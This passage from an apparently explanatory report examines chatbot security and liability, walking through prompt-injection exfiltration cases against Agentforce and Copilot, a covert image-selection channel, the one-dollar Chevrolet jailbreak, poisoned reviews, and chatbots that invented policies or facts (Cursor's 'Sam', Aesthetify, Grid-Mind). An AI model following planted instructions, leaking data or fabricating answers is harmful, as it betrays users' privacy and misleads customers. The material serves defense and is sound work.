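A year after ForcedLeak, Zenity's researchers extracted data from Agentforce through the same kind of public form. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that text planted in the form made the agent query account records and send out company names and deal sizes. The attacker needed no Salesforce account, and an employee only had to ask the agent to process a new lead.

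The Trusted URLs check should have removed the address. According to Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, the check mishandled some domain endings and character sequences, so it failed to recognise an outside address that the browser then used. Poireault describes the leak as DNS-based, while Antipov describes an image request to the attacker's server. The two accounts are compatible, because the browser must look up the server's name before requesting the image.

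After the data had left, Agentforce could still display a notice that security policy had blocked the content. An employee who saw it would probably have thought the protection had worked and seen no reason to report anything.

Data could also leak through Slack, which fetches the pages behind posted links to build previews. A link from the agent could therefore leak data as soon as it appeared. In a separate flaw, the agent could reply in Slack discussions without confirmation and without making clear who had prompted the message, so an outsider could send phishing messages through a trusted colleague's tool.

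The planted lead stayed in the database, and every request about it gave the instructions another chance. If a model follows such text with probability *p* each time it reads it, the chance of at least one success in *n* readings is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a model follows an instruction in stored text only 5 percent of the time, the chance that it does so at least once in 20 readings is 64 percent, assuming the readings are independent. A low attack success rate in a test that reads each record once therefore doesn't show that stored text is safe when it is read repeatedly.

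Zenity reported the problems on 1 June 2026. Poireault writes that the address check was fixed on 18 August, and Antipov writes that Zenity confirmed the fix the next day. By 21 September Zenity had confirmed fixes for the whole chain, and it published its findings three days later. Risky actions in Slack now need the user's confirmation by default.

### ReLeak and exits outside the browser

*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents three zero-click attacks on Copilot as a sequel to EchoLeak. The team behind EchoLeak, now part of Cato Networks, published them on 3 December 2026. Each attack starts with an email that the victim doesn't have to open.

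One of them used Bing's image service again. Cato reported its findings between 29 July and 20 August, after Microsoft repaired SearchLeak in June (Faisal, 2026, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*), so that repair must have left some route through Bing open. Microsoft closed that route on 15 November.

The other two attacks didn't depend on the victim's browser. In one, Copilot saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file with the private data in a link. Antipov (2026) reports in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* that Microsoft's servers contacted the link's address while processing the file in the background, one to eight minutes after the conversation had ended. In the other, code that Copilot ran in an isolated environment reached the internet, although Microsoft's documentation rules out network traffic there. Microsoft fixed the file leak on 11 November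 and the code leak on 17 September. Cato knew of no customers who had lost data.

A CSP applies only in the browser, so an operator whose chatbot can create documents, send email or run code also has to restrict the network access of the servers that do that work. If Larkfield's chatbot produces a PDF invoice, the software that creates the PDF shouldn't load images from addresses the model wrote.

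Zenity concludes from this history that patches can't remove the risk and that companies need a dedicated security layer of the kind it sells. The claim about patches fits the evidence, at least for products that let a model choose web addresses. The need for a dedicated layer is less convincing for a shop, which can drop most outside images and build its links in ordinary code without buying anything.

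### What each control would have stopped

The next table shows the likely effect of five controls on the leaks in the four main attacks, if the site applies each control to the finished HTML before the browser displays it. A control that runs earlier can miss an unusual form of Markdown, as in EchoLeak, and one that runs later acts after the browser has sent the request that leaks the data, as in SearchLeak.

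| Control | EchoLeak | ForcedLeak | SearchLeak | SalesBleed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show no remote images | Stops the image, not a link | Stops it | Stops it | Stops the image, not the Slack preview |
| Fetch all images through the site's own server | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it |
| List exact servers instead of wildcards | Stops it if the list omits the Teams server | Doesn't stop it | Stops it if the list omits Bing | Stops it if the check reads addresses as the browser does |
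| Allow only complete addresses known beforehand | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it if the check also covers Slack |
| Show the full address of each link | No effect on the image | No effect | No effect | No effect |

For a support chatbot, showing no remote images is the best place to start. Larkfield can still display product photos. The model returns a product number, and the page adds the photo from the shop's own records. The shop loses pictures from elsewhere, such as a manufacturer's diagram of the Tern's valve, unless staff copy them to its own server. An assistant that searches the web or summarises reports with charts would lose more.

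Larkfield should also set its CSP to allow images only from its own image server, in case the renderer misses something. It first has to check whether that server fetches images from addresses it is given. Many shops run a resizing service that does this, and such a service would forward private data much as Bing did.

### Images through the site's own server

An image proxy is a server that fetches pictures for visitors and hides their network addresses from other sites. If the proxy fetches any web address the model writes, it doesn't prevent leaks, because it passes on the private data in that address. Such a proxy also lets an attacker send requests to systems inside the operator's network.

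A proxy can prevent leaks if it serves only images that the operator approved in advance. When Larkfield indexes its staff-written pages, it can download each image and store a copy under a random name. The model can then refer to images by those names, and the proxy refuses requests for any others. Signing the image addresses would also work if the server signs them at indexing time. If the server instead signs any address that appears in an answer, it will also sign the attacker's.

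This requires storage and some engineering. It also prevents the chatbot from showing images it finds during a conversation, so it suits a shop with a stable catalogue better than a research assistant.

### Exact allowlists

Listing exact server names avoids admitting every server under a domain, as a wildcard does. This matters most on domains where strangers can get a subdomain or where many teams run their own services. Developers like wildcards because exact lists need more maintenance. If a supplier moves its pictures to a new server, images break until someone updates the list.

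Even with an exact CSP entry, somebody has to keep checking who owns the domain and whether the server will contact other addresses on request. A CSP can also restrict images to a particular path on a server, but it ignores the query, the part of an address after the question mark, so an attacker can put the data there. If Bing's image search needs to be on the list, no CSP entry can permit its harmless uses and block the harmful ones.

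### Addresses known before the private data

An address that existed before the model read Ana's order can't contain anything from that order. Larkfield can use this to separate safe links from unsafe ones without judging what they look like. Let *A* be the set of complete addresses that its software collected from staff-written pages before the conversation. The software keeps a link or image with address *a* only if

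$$a\in A$$

and removes it otherwise. The comparison covers every character, including the query. It doesn't require the software to work out which part of an address is the domain, so it avoids the kind of misreading behind SalesBleed. The worst result of an unusual spelling is that a genuine link disappears.

The rule also removes some useful links. A tracking page for Ana's parcel has her order number in its address, and a returns form may have her details filled in. Larkfield's software can create those links itself. The model writes a placeholder for the tracking link, and the server replaces it with the right address for the logged-in account. Links the model finds through a live web search are harder to keep, unless the server records the results before any private data enters the conversation.

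A small leak can remain, because the choice among known addresses carries information. Suppose an attacker gets 60 image addresses into *A*, ten for each position of a six-digit code. The planted text tells the model to display the six images that match the digits, and the attacker reads the code from the requests. In general, *k* images, each chosen from *n* alternatives, can carry

$$k\log_2 n \text{ bits}$$

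which comes to about 19.9 bits for six images and ten digits, enough to single out one code in a million. Larkfield should therefore never collect addresses from reviews or other user-supplied content. If all the addresses lead to its own site, an outsider can't see which ones a customer's browser requested.

### Showing where a link goes

A chat window can show a link's full address beside or instead of its label, or open a confirmation page that shows the destination before the visitor continues. Ana might then notice that "Track your parcel" leads to an unknown site and that the address contains her postcode.

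This is the weakest of the five controls. It doesn't stop leaks through images, which load before the customer can read anything, and an attacker can have the model encode the data to look like the long strings in many legitimate addresses. Full addresses also clutter an answer, particularly on a phone, and an extra page before every link will annoy customers, who will soon learn to click through it. Larkfield could show the extra page only for links that leave its own site, so that customers see it less often and may still read it.

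## False or unauthorised answers and who is responsible for them

A chatbot's false answer can cost a customer money even if it runs no code and leaks no data. Suppose Ana asks Larkfield's chatbot whether she can return a stove after 40 days. The chatbot says yes, but the limit is 30 days. Ana has no reason to doubt the answer, so she waits and misses the deadline.

### Four sources of a bad answer

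The same wrong answer can come about in four ways, and a full record of the conversation would usually show which one it was.

| Source | How the 40 days could get into the answer | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| The model invents it | Larkfield's pages give no limit for this kind of return, so the model makes one up | No retrieved passage mentions 40 days |
| Retrieval supplies an outdated or wrong passage | The knowledge base still contains last Christmas's extended returns policy | Larkfield's own old text |
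| The visitor coaxes it out | A visitor tells the chatbot to agree to whatever they ask | The instruction, in the visitor's own messages |
| A third party plants it | A review announces a new 40-day policy | A passage that a customer wrote |

To fix a false or unauthorised answer, Larkfield needs to know where it came from. Staff can delete an old policy or a planted review, but if the model generated the answer without a source, they have to write the missing passage or get the model to output "I don't know". Many operators can't trace the source because their plugin doesn't record the retrieved passages.

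### An invented login policy

In April 2025, customers of Cursor, an AI programming assistant, found that it logged them out when they switched devices. One asked customer support and got an email from "Sam" that described "one device per subscription as a core security feature", according to eWeek. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that the policy didn't exist and that Sam was a bot. Users announced they were cancelling their subscriptions. One of the company's founders apologised on Reddit and said the company was investigating a bug that logged people out.

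The company was still looking for the cause, so the chatbot probably had no document that explained it, and better retrieval wouldn't have helped. The correct reply was that support didn't know yet, but the model produced a plausible reason instead.

### Measuring how often models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this tendency with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that a model has to answer from memory. The firm takes the questions that a model failed to answer correctly and calculates how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. It calls this the hallucination rate.

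A high hallucination rate doesn't mean that a model gets most of its answers wrong, because the rate excludes questions the model got right. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 10 of the other 20, its hallucination rate is 50 percent.

A support chatbot also has the company's documents to read. Its error rate *e* is roughly

$$e = u\,g + (1-u)\,m$$

where *u* is the share of questions that the documents don't answer, *g* is the share of those on which the chatbot guesses wrongly, and *m* is its error rate on questions that the documents do answer. Suppose Larkfield's documents cover 95 percent of questions and the chatbot gets 1 percent of those wrong. If it guesses wrongly on half of the remaining questions, its error rate is about 3.5 percent. If it does so on 4 percent of them, the rate is about 1.2 percent. A model's tendency to guess therefore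 matters, but much less than the gap between 50 and 4 percent suggests, and it matters less still if the documents have few gaps.

Larkfield can't simply use the published rate as *g* either. Its system prompt can tell the model to decline when the documents have no answer, which should lower the rate. But a passage that nearly answers the question may lead the model to make a guess it wouldn't have made from memory. The test also can't detect a chatbot that accurately repeats an outdated policy, since the model isn't guessing. To get an error rate that describes its own chatbot, Larkfield has to measure it on its own customers' questions.

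### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's wrong answer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, Canada.

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are cheaper tickets for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the chatbot's reply, passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the date on the ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied within a week for a refund of the difference.

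The airline refused. The words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that passengers couldn't apply after travelling. In February 2023 an employee admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed to that link.

Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it had been careless in making the statement, that relying on the statement was reasonable, and that doing so caused a loss. The airline offered three main defences:

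- It argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers replied that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.
- It argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of a website more than another, or check one against the other.
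- It relied on the terms of its tariff, the contract with passengers. But it never gave the tribunal the text of those terms, so this defence failed for lack of evidence.

Gowling WLG, a law firm, says the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. That was Rivers's summary of the effect of the airline's argument, which he called "a remarkable submission". The airline had not explained why it thought it wasn't liable.

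Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what two bereavement fares would have cost. With interest and fees, the total was $812.02. Rivers seems to have made a small mistake in the airline's favour. The two tickets cost $794.98 and $845.38, or $1,640.36 together, but he calculated the damages from $1,630.36.

People often cite the Air Canada case as an example of a language model inventing a policy, but this is probably wrong. Best Lawyers reports that an Air Canada spokesperson later said the airline had developed the chatbot before generative AI, so the reply may have been an outdated or badly written text that someone at the airline wrote. This hardly weakens the ruling, because Rivers held that it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or a fixed page. It matters more that a small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts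 and that this one followed a weak defence.

### The one-dollar car

In December 2023, Chris Bakke told the chatbot of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, to agree with anything the customer wrote and to call each reply a legally binding offer. It then agreed to sell him a new Chevrolet Tahoe for $1, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. This was direct prompt injection in its simplest form. A second report in the database says that the chatbot's supplier soon shut it down on that dealer's site. The reporter's opinion, which is not a court ruling, is that the deal wasn't legally binding.

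Under the test in *Moffatt*, Bakke's claim would fail. He had supplied the words of the promise himself and knew that nobody at the dealership had agreed to it, so he couldn't reasonably rely on it. He also lost nothing. Moffatt, by contrast, asked an ordinary question, got a believable answer and spent over $1,600 because of it.

Bakke could instead have argued that he and the dealer had a contract. He then wouldn't have had to show that the dealer was careless or that he had lost money. But common-law courts generally don't let a buyer enforce an offer that the buyer knew was a mistake, and a buyer offered a new car for $1 would probably know that.

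A visitor could also get the chatbot to make a more believable promise, such as a 20 percent discount. Larkfield couldn't then detect the trick from the price alone, and would need the whole conversation to see how the promise came about. Moffatt's evidence was a screenshot, and the airline had admitted that the wording was misleading. But a visitor can fake a screenshot or forge the chat history, so Larkfield needs its own copy of each conversation on a server. The copy also protects an honest customer who forgot to take a screenshot.

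### A car dealer's bot called Quinn

A case from Toronto in June 2026 falls between Moffatt's and Bakke's. According to The Autopian, a customer named Giacomelli wanted to sell a BMW back to the dealer BMW Toronto and texted with its online representative, Quinn. Quinn offered $27,162.79, the amount still owed on the car. Giacomelli asked for $28,000, and Quinn called that reasonable and suggested coming in that afternoon to settle it. Moments later a sales consultant phoned to withdraw the offer, explaining that Quinn was an AI chatbot and had made a mistake.

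Giacomelli had bargained, as most car buyers do, but hadn't manipulated the chatbot or known it was one. The price was also believable. According to Edelstein's *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3*, the dealer honoured the offer, at an extra cost of $5,000, after the broadcaster CBC contacted it.

No court ruled on the dispute, and Giacomelli might not have won. The dealer withdrew the offer so quickly that he had little time to lose anything by relying on it, so a claim like Moffatt's would have been weak even if he had acted honestly. Much would have depended on whether the messages had already formed a contract.

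### Two German rulings of 2026

On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm decided a case much closer to Larkfield's situation, about a chatbot that was supposed to draw on a company's own texts. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW brought the case and has published the judgment. The defendant, Aesthetify, offers cosmetic treatments. Its two managing directors are doctors known on social media as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick (DLA Piper, 2026).

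In April 2025 someone asked the chatbot whether the two doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It answered yes and offered an appointment. Neither had completed specialist training. When asked two further questions, the chatbot gave two more specialist titles, neither of which exists.

Aesthetify argued that its contractor had trained the chatbot only on the company's web pages and FAQs. Both sides agreed that these contained no false claims about the two doctors' qualifications. However, the website had at some point advertised other doctors at the company who did have specialist titles, one of them in plastic surgery. The model may have attributed a colleague's title to the two doctors. The judgment calls the answers hallucinations and doesn't examine their cause, but the case shows that a chatbot can give false answers even if its source material is accurate.

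The court held that the answers were Aesthetify's own commercial statements, however independently the software produced them, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was a third party. After the association complained, Aesthetify had added an instruction to answer neutrally when a question contained the German word for a specialist, and a filter that blocked the word in answers. The court treated these changes as proof that Aesthetify controlled the chatbot. It found that the company could have made them before launch, because they were easy and patients were bound to ask about qualifications. It also held Aesthetify responsible for the contractor's work.

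Under this reasoning, a company that fixes its chatbot is still in a better position than one that leaves the answers online. In practice, it makes operators responsible for anticipating obvious questions. For Larkfield, these would include questions about returns, prices and whether a stove is safe to use in a tent.

The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each further violation, and to pay €260 towards the association's costs. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the ruling wasn't final in June, and Aesthetify had permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. The judges expressly left open whether a company is also liable when a user provokes a false answer with a loaded question, so the ruling doesn't settle a case like Bakke's.

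Sixteen days later, a regional court in Munich granted an interim injunction against Google over AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. One summary had wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). Search engines have some protection from liability for the pages they link to, but DW reports that the judges didn't extend it to the summaries, because Google's software evaluates the results and rewords them. The court therefore treated the summary as a new statement by Google. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, welcome the decision as necessary accountability. Google announced an appeal, according to ASIS International.

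### When an outsider planted the answer

None of these rulings involved text that an attacker had planted. If a fake review leads Larkfield's chatbot to give Ana a fraudster's telephone number, Larkfield is a victim too. It can blame the stranger who wrote the review, an argument that Aesthetify lacked because it could blame only its own software.

Larkfield could still be liable. Under the test in *Moffatt*, a court would ask whether the shop took reasonable care to keep its chatbot accurate. Researchers have published warnings about indirect prompt injection since 2023, so a shop that feeds unchecked reviews to its chatbot would struggle to argue that the problem was unforeseeable.

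The Munich court's reasoning also suggests that a review restated in the chatbot's own words looks like Larkfield's statement, whereas if the page shows the review unedited beside the answer, under the customer's name, Larkfield looks more like a host of someone else's opinion. SKW Schwarz, a German law firm, similarly reads the Munich case and a second decision to mean that companies largely lose the protection that hosts and search engines have once people understand the output as the company's own statement. Keeping reviews out of the model's input therefore probably lowers the legal risk as well as the security risk, though no court in the cases described here has yet applied this reasoning to a planted review.

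### The duty to tell people they are talking to AI

Neither Giacomelli nor the Cursor customer knew that a bot had written the messages. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply this duty, and the Commission's question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, summarises the main points.

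The duty to tell people they are dealing with AI covers systems that hold a genuine two-way exchange directly with them. It doesn't cover software that only collects data or sends automatic responses. People must be told clearly and at the start of the first interaction. The only exception mentioned applies when a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with AI, and the Commission wants companies to read this exception narrowly. A chatbot with a human name and no label would be unlikely to qualify.

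The duty falls on the provider, which is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under their own name. If Larkfield uses a plugin company's chatbot under that company's brand, the plugin company is the provider, but Larkfield is the provider if it commissions its own chatbot. It is less clear who the provider is when a shop puts its own name on a ready-made plugin, so it is safest for the shop to display the notice itself. A provider outside the EU still has this duty if people use the system's output in the EU. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, although authorities can take a small company's size into account.

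Article 50 also requires providers to mark generated text so that software can detect it. Systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with this requirement.

Labelling a chatbot as AI at the top of the chat window costs almost nothing. eWeek reports that Cursor now labels its AI support emails. A label lets customers know they are talking to an AI, but it doesn't make the answers more accurate, and the shop is still responsible for them.

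### What a disclaimer can do

Many chat windows carry a line such as "AI can make mistakes", but the two German rulings suggest that this gives a company little protection in Germany. Aesthetify argued that customers know chatbots make errors and would check the doctors' profiles. The court found no basis for this and thought that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's. It cited no research for that view. It also argued, more convincingly, that Aesthetify would hardly have put a chatbot on its website if it expected customers to distrust it.

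ASIS International reports that the court in the Munich case considered it insufficient to show a notice advising users to verify the information. DW reports a finding that nothing in the summary indicated it might be unreliable. Both reports can be true if the notice was general and the summary stated the false claim as fact.

The Canadian tribunal didn't decide whether a well-drafted term could have protected Air Canada, because the airline never produced its terms. Brent Arnold, a litigator at Gowling WLG, thought a company would need a lot of highly visible language disclaiming responsibility for what its chatbot said. Such a notice would undermine the purpose of a support chatbot. Consumer law in many countries also limits how far a business can exclude its liability.

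A narrow notice is more useful than a general one. Larkfield could state beside the chat box that only the checkout page sets prices and that the chatbot can't approve exceptions to the returns policy. A customer who has read this can't reasonably rely on a special price from the chatbot, so the notice would help both when customers coax the chatbot into a discount and when they honestly misunderstand, as Giacomelli did. It would help much less in a case like Moffatt's, where the customer asks what the policy is. The chatbot is there to answer that question, and Air Canada was held liable even though its chatbot had linked to the correct rule.

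## Checks on an answer before the customer sees it

Before Larkfield's server sends an answer to Ana's browser, it can correct the answer, block it or pass her question to an employee. Checking is easier if the model has to write fewer facts.

### Filling in facts from a database

If Ana asks what a Tern costs and how long she would have to return it, the server can fill in the price and the returns period from the shop's database, using placeholders like the one for her tracking link. The model doesn't generate the price, so it can't get a digit wrong.

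For questions about policy, Larkfield can go further by having the model choose an approved passage instead of writing an answer. Staff write the passages, which cover returns, delivery and warranties. The model reads the question and returns the number of one passage, or zero if none fits. The server rejects any other output, and the page shows the chosen passage word for word.

Writing a passage for every question takes a lot of staff time, so some systems copy sentences from existing documents instead. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) applies one such system to research papers. The model can't introduce a false statement of its own, but it may select the wrong text. The best selector scored 53.6 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines how much of the selected text was relevant with how much of the relevant text it selected. The test had only 20 questions, and the annotators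 found some of the choices subjective. Selecting text from a returns page should be easier than from a paper on parsing algorithms. However, copying doesn't protect against a planted review, because the system would copy the fraudster's telephone number exactly.

Even with placeholders, the model can choose the Heron's price instead of the Tern's, or put the right number in a wrong sentence, such as "You don't have to return it within 30 days."

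A language model can ignore the database and write a number itself. *Grid-Mind* (2026) describes an assistant for engineers who assess new connections to an electricity grid. Simulation software calculates the connection limits, but when asked for one, DeepSeek-R1 skipped the software and answered "approximately 127 MW", although the verified limit was 3.9 MW. A model that fetches the right data can still make errors when it retypes it. *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset of errors in answers that use tools, includes cases where the model swaps values from the tool's result, invents amounts, or adds comments that the result doesn't support.

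The server should therefore look for facts that the model wrote outside the placeholders. The scanner in *Grid-Mind* searches for fixed patterns, such as a number followed by "MW", so it can miss a paraphrase. A scanner for dollar amounts on Larkfield's site would miss "ninety dollars" and "half price". Rejecting every number outside a placeholder would catch more, but would also block harmless advice to pack two canisters.

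Larkfield should use placeholders or approved passages for prices, balances, refunds and safety instructions, where a wrong word can be expensive or dangerous. Both methods make answers stiffer, and questions that no passage covers have to go to an employee. Advice on which stove suits a winter trip still needs free text.

### Checking each claim in an answer

Free text needs a grounding check, which tests whether the retrieved passages support each claim. For example, Ana writes about her Tern stove, "I've used my Tern once. Can I still return it?" The search finds this sentence on the returns page: "You can return an unused stove within 30 days of delivery for a full refund." The model drafts this reply: "Yes, you can return your Tern within 30 days of delivery, even if you've used it. We'll refund the full price and pay the postage."

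The checker splits the draft into four claims and compares each with the passage.

| Claim | What the passage says about it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ana has 30 days from delivery | The same period | Supported |
| She can return a used stove | Only unused stoves qualify | Contradicted |
| Larkfield refunds the full price | A full refund, for unused stoves | Supported |
| Larkfield pays the postage | Nothing | Unsupported |

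*vLLM Semantic Router* (2026), which describes software that directs questions to different models, also separates contradicted text from unsupported text. The distinction helps Larkfield find the cause of a faulty answer. A contradiction suggests that the model misread the page, while an unsupported claim may mean that staff need to write something about postage.

If the server deletes the two failed claims from the draft, Ana reads, "You can return your Tern within 30 days of delivery. We'll refund the full price." Both claims passed the check, but she asked about a used stove and would reasonably conclude that she can return it. Splitting the answer into claims separated the refund from its condition. The server should discard the draft and show the sentence from the returns page, or hand the question to an employee.

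*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compares three automatic repairs: deleting a doubtful claim, replacing it with text from the source, and having a model rewrite it. The repairs were tested on 916 answers that a detector had flagged in RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people have marked the unsupported parts. Three other models judged the results. One found unsupported content in 91 percent of the original answers, 65 percent after deletion and 71 percent after rewriting. Another found it in 98 percent after rewriting, so the exact rates are unreliable, but all three judges ranked the repairs in the same order.

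Deletion kept 64 percent of the text, compared with 80 percent for rewriting. Replacement sometimes produced nonsense, in one case swapping a claim about a restaurant's atmosphere for a sentence about its menu. The repairs also altered 147 of the 176 answers that the detector had flagged by mistake. For a shop, showing the source passage or handing the conversation to a person is safer than letting software edit the answer.

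### How accurate grounding checks are

Answers from better models still need checking. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard that measures how often models hallucinate when they summarise a supplied document. Among the latest models from four large developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI), the lowest rate was 6.5 percent and the highest 19.2 percent.

Checkers make many mistakes too. Hobbs and Hinson tested theirs on LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark of 29,320 claims with source documents. The benchmark uses balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it catches. Random guessing scores 50 percent, and the best systems scored about 79.5 percent in November 2026. Hobbs and Hinson sell one of these systems, but its nearest rival has almost the same score.

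| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught |
|---|---|---|
| First model alone | 89% | 67% |
| Second model alone | 88% | 66% |
| Combined system with three models | 82% | 77% |

An answer usually contains several claims, and one false alarm is enough to hold it up. If a correct answer has four claims and the checker accepts each with probability 0.89, it accepts the whole answer with probability

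$$0.89^4 \approx 0.63$$

and so stops more than a third of correct answers. This assumes that the errors are independent and that Larkfield's claims are as difficult as those in the benchmark. Short claims about a returns period are probably easier.

Checkers have particular trouble finding one wrong detail in a long, mostly correct text. In one part of the benchmark, news summaries contained 57 unsupported claims. The first model caught 21 of them, and the combined system caught 33, partly because it read the summaries one sentence at a time.

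The detectors in *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) took 53 to 198 milliseconds per answer on a data-centre graphics processor, a delay that a customer would hardly notice. The most accurate combination reached an F1 of 0.82 on a test set in which 35 percent of the answers were bad.

One component was a probe, a simple classifier applied to the internal activity of a second model as that model processes the question, passages and answer. The best version of the probe scored 0.76 by itself, but its score fell to about 0.40 on the output of two chatbots that gave bad answers only about 10 percent of the time. A well-run shop should have a lower rate of bad answers than that, so Larkfield can't expect to match the published average.

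A developer might instead ask a model whether an answer contains anything unsupported. Rathmayr and colleagues tried this with the same four models they had used for the probes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models' replies scored between 0.42 and 0.73, while the probes scored at least 0.88. The models were small open ones from 2024, and a stronger model would probably do better when asked directly.

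Some false alarms are easy to avoid. *HalluDetect* (2025) describes a checker for a consumer-law chatbot that at first flagged "Feel free to ask..." because no source document contained that offer. A second step rated how serious each problem was. The *vLLM Semantic Router* saves time by first classifying whether a question needs a factual check. That classification can be wrong, so Larkfield should always check answers about money or safety.

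### Why the check approves a planted claim

A grounding check compares the answer with the passages and never tests the passages themselves. If *C* is the set of claims in an answer and *D* the set of retrieved passages, the answer passes when

$$D \text{ supports } c \quad \text{for every } c \in C$$

Suppose a review in *D* gives a fraudster's phone number for refunds and the model repeats it. The checker finds the number in the review and approves the answer. Even a perfect checker would do the same, because the claim matches its source.

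Honest mistakes in a source document pass the check for the same reason. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a document that states that water boils at 100°C at every altitude. An answer that gives 100°C for the summit of Everest is grounded in that document but false, because water boils there at about 70°C. A shop that sells camping stoves could easily have a page with this error.

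*Trustworthy RAG* (Giri, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector that combines a grounding check with a search for signs of tampering, such as commands in a passage or contradictions between passages. In a mixed set of attacks, the grounding check alone caught none of the poisoned cases, and the full detector caught 40 percent. The full detector caught every passage with an added instruction but none in which the attacker had only swapped a name or number. A swapped telephone number leaves no suspicious wording to find, but each test had about 15 poisoned cases, so the true detection rate for swaps could be as high as 20 percent.

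Larkfield can improve the check by giving the checker fewer passages than the model reads. The model may read reviews to describe how the Tern performs in wind, but the checker compares claims about refunds, prices and contact details only with text that staff wrote. That text doesn't contain the fraudster's number, so the server blocks it. Keeping the review from the checker also helps if the checker is a language model that might follow instructions planted there, though the answer could still repeat some of those instructions.

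The narrower check depends on correct author labels and on staff keeping their pages current. Last Christmas's extended returns policy would still pass, because Larkfield wrote it. If temporary policies had expiry dates, the software could leave out expired ones.

### Testing the citations

Many chatbots put a link or a number after each statement to show where it came from. A citation helps Ana check the answer only if it leads to a real source that Larkfield wrote and that supports the statement.

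Early models often invented their sources. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports a 2023 study in which 55 percent of GPT-3.5's citations and 18 percent of GPT-4's didn't exist. More recent errors are harder to spot. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) examined 5,140 legal citations from 15 models. Only 1.6 percent were to laws that don't exist, but 45.2 percent were to real laws that didn't support the statement. A check that only looks for invented sources would miss most of these errors. GPT-5.4 was right 90.3 percent of the time and the weakest model 23.1 percent. The two studies cover different subjects, so comparing them doesn't give a precise measure of progress.

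In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports from web searches, then tested whether each link worked, whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. For the leading commercial models, at least 94 percent of the links worked and over 80 percent of the pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39 to 77 percent of the claims. Another model judged the citations and counted uncertain cases as failures, so the true figures may be somewhat higher.

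More searching made the citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of GPT-5.4's claims that were supported by their citations fell from 79 to 17 percent, and Claude Opus 4.6's share fell from 80 to 58 percent. A shop's chatbot usually works from a few passages, so its task is closer to the test with a limit of 2 calls, where about one claim in five still lacked support.

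One reason may be that models don't reliably cite the passage they used. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes research by van Dort and Heuss, who examined a model's internal workings and found that whether the model attached a citation was separate from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement. A citation at the end of a sentence is therefore weak evidence that the model drew the sentence from the cited passage.

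Larkfield's server can run three tests on every citation if the model cites passages by number instead of writing web addresses.

| Test | How the server does it | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | Looks for the number among the passages retrieved for this question | A real passage on another subject |
| It supports the sentence | Runs the grounding check on that sentence and that passage alone | A planted or outdated passage |
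| The operator wrote it | Reads the author label in the shop's records | A mistake by Larkfield's staff |

The first and third tests are simple lookups. The second has the same error rates as a grounding check. It is also stricter than checking against all the passages together, because a correct sentence may combine information from two pages, in which case the model should cite both.

The third test would have exposed the forum comment that Ayoub and De Ceukelaire planted. Larkfield can still cite reviews under a heading such as "What customers say", so that Ana knows the shop didn't write them.

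### Classifiers and rare bad answers

An output classifier checks for insults, dangerous instructions or answers unrelated to the shop. It scores the answer, often together with the question, for each category. If a score exceeds a threshold, the server blocks the answer or sends it for review. A classifier doesn't need a source passage, so it can catch abuse that a grounding check would miss, but it usually can't detect a factual error, such as a returns period given as 40 days instead of 30.

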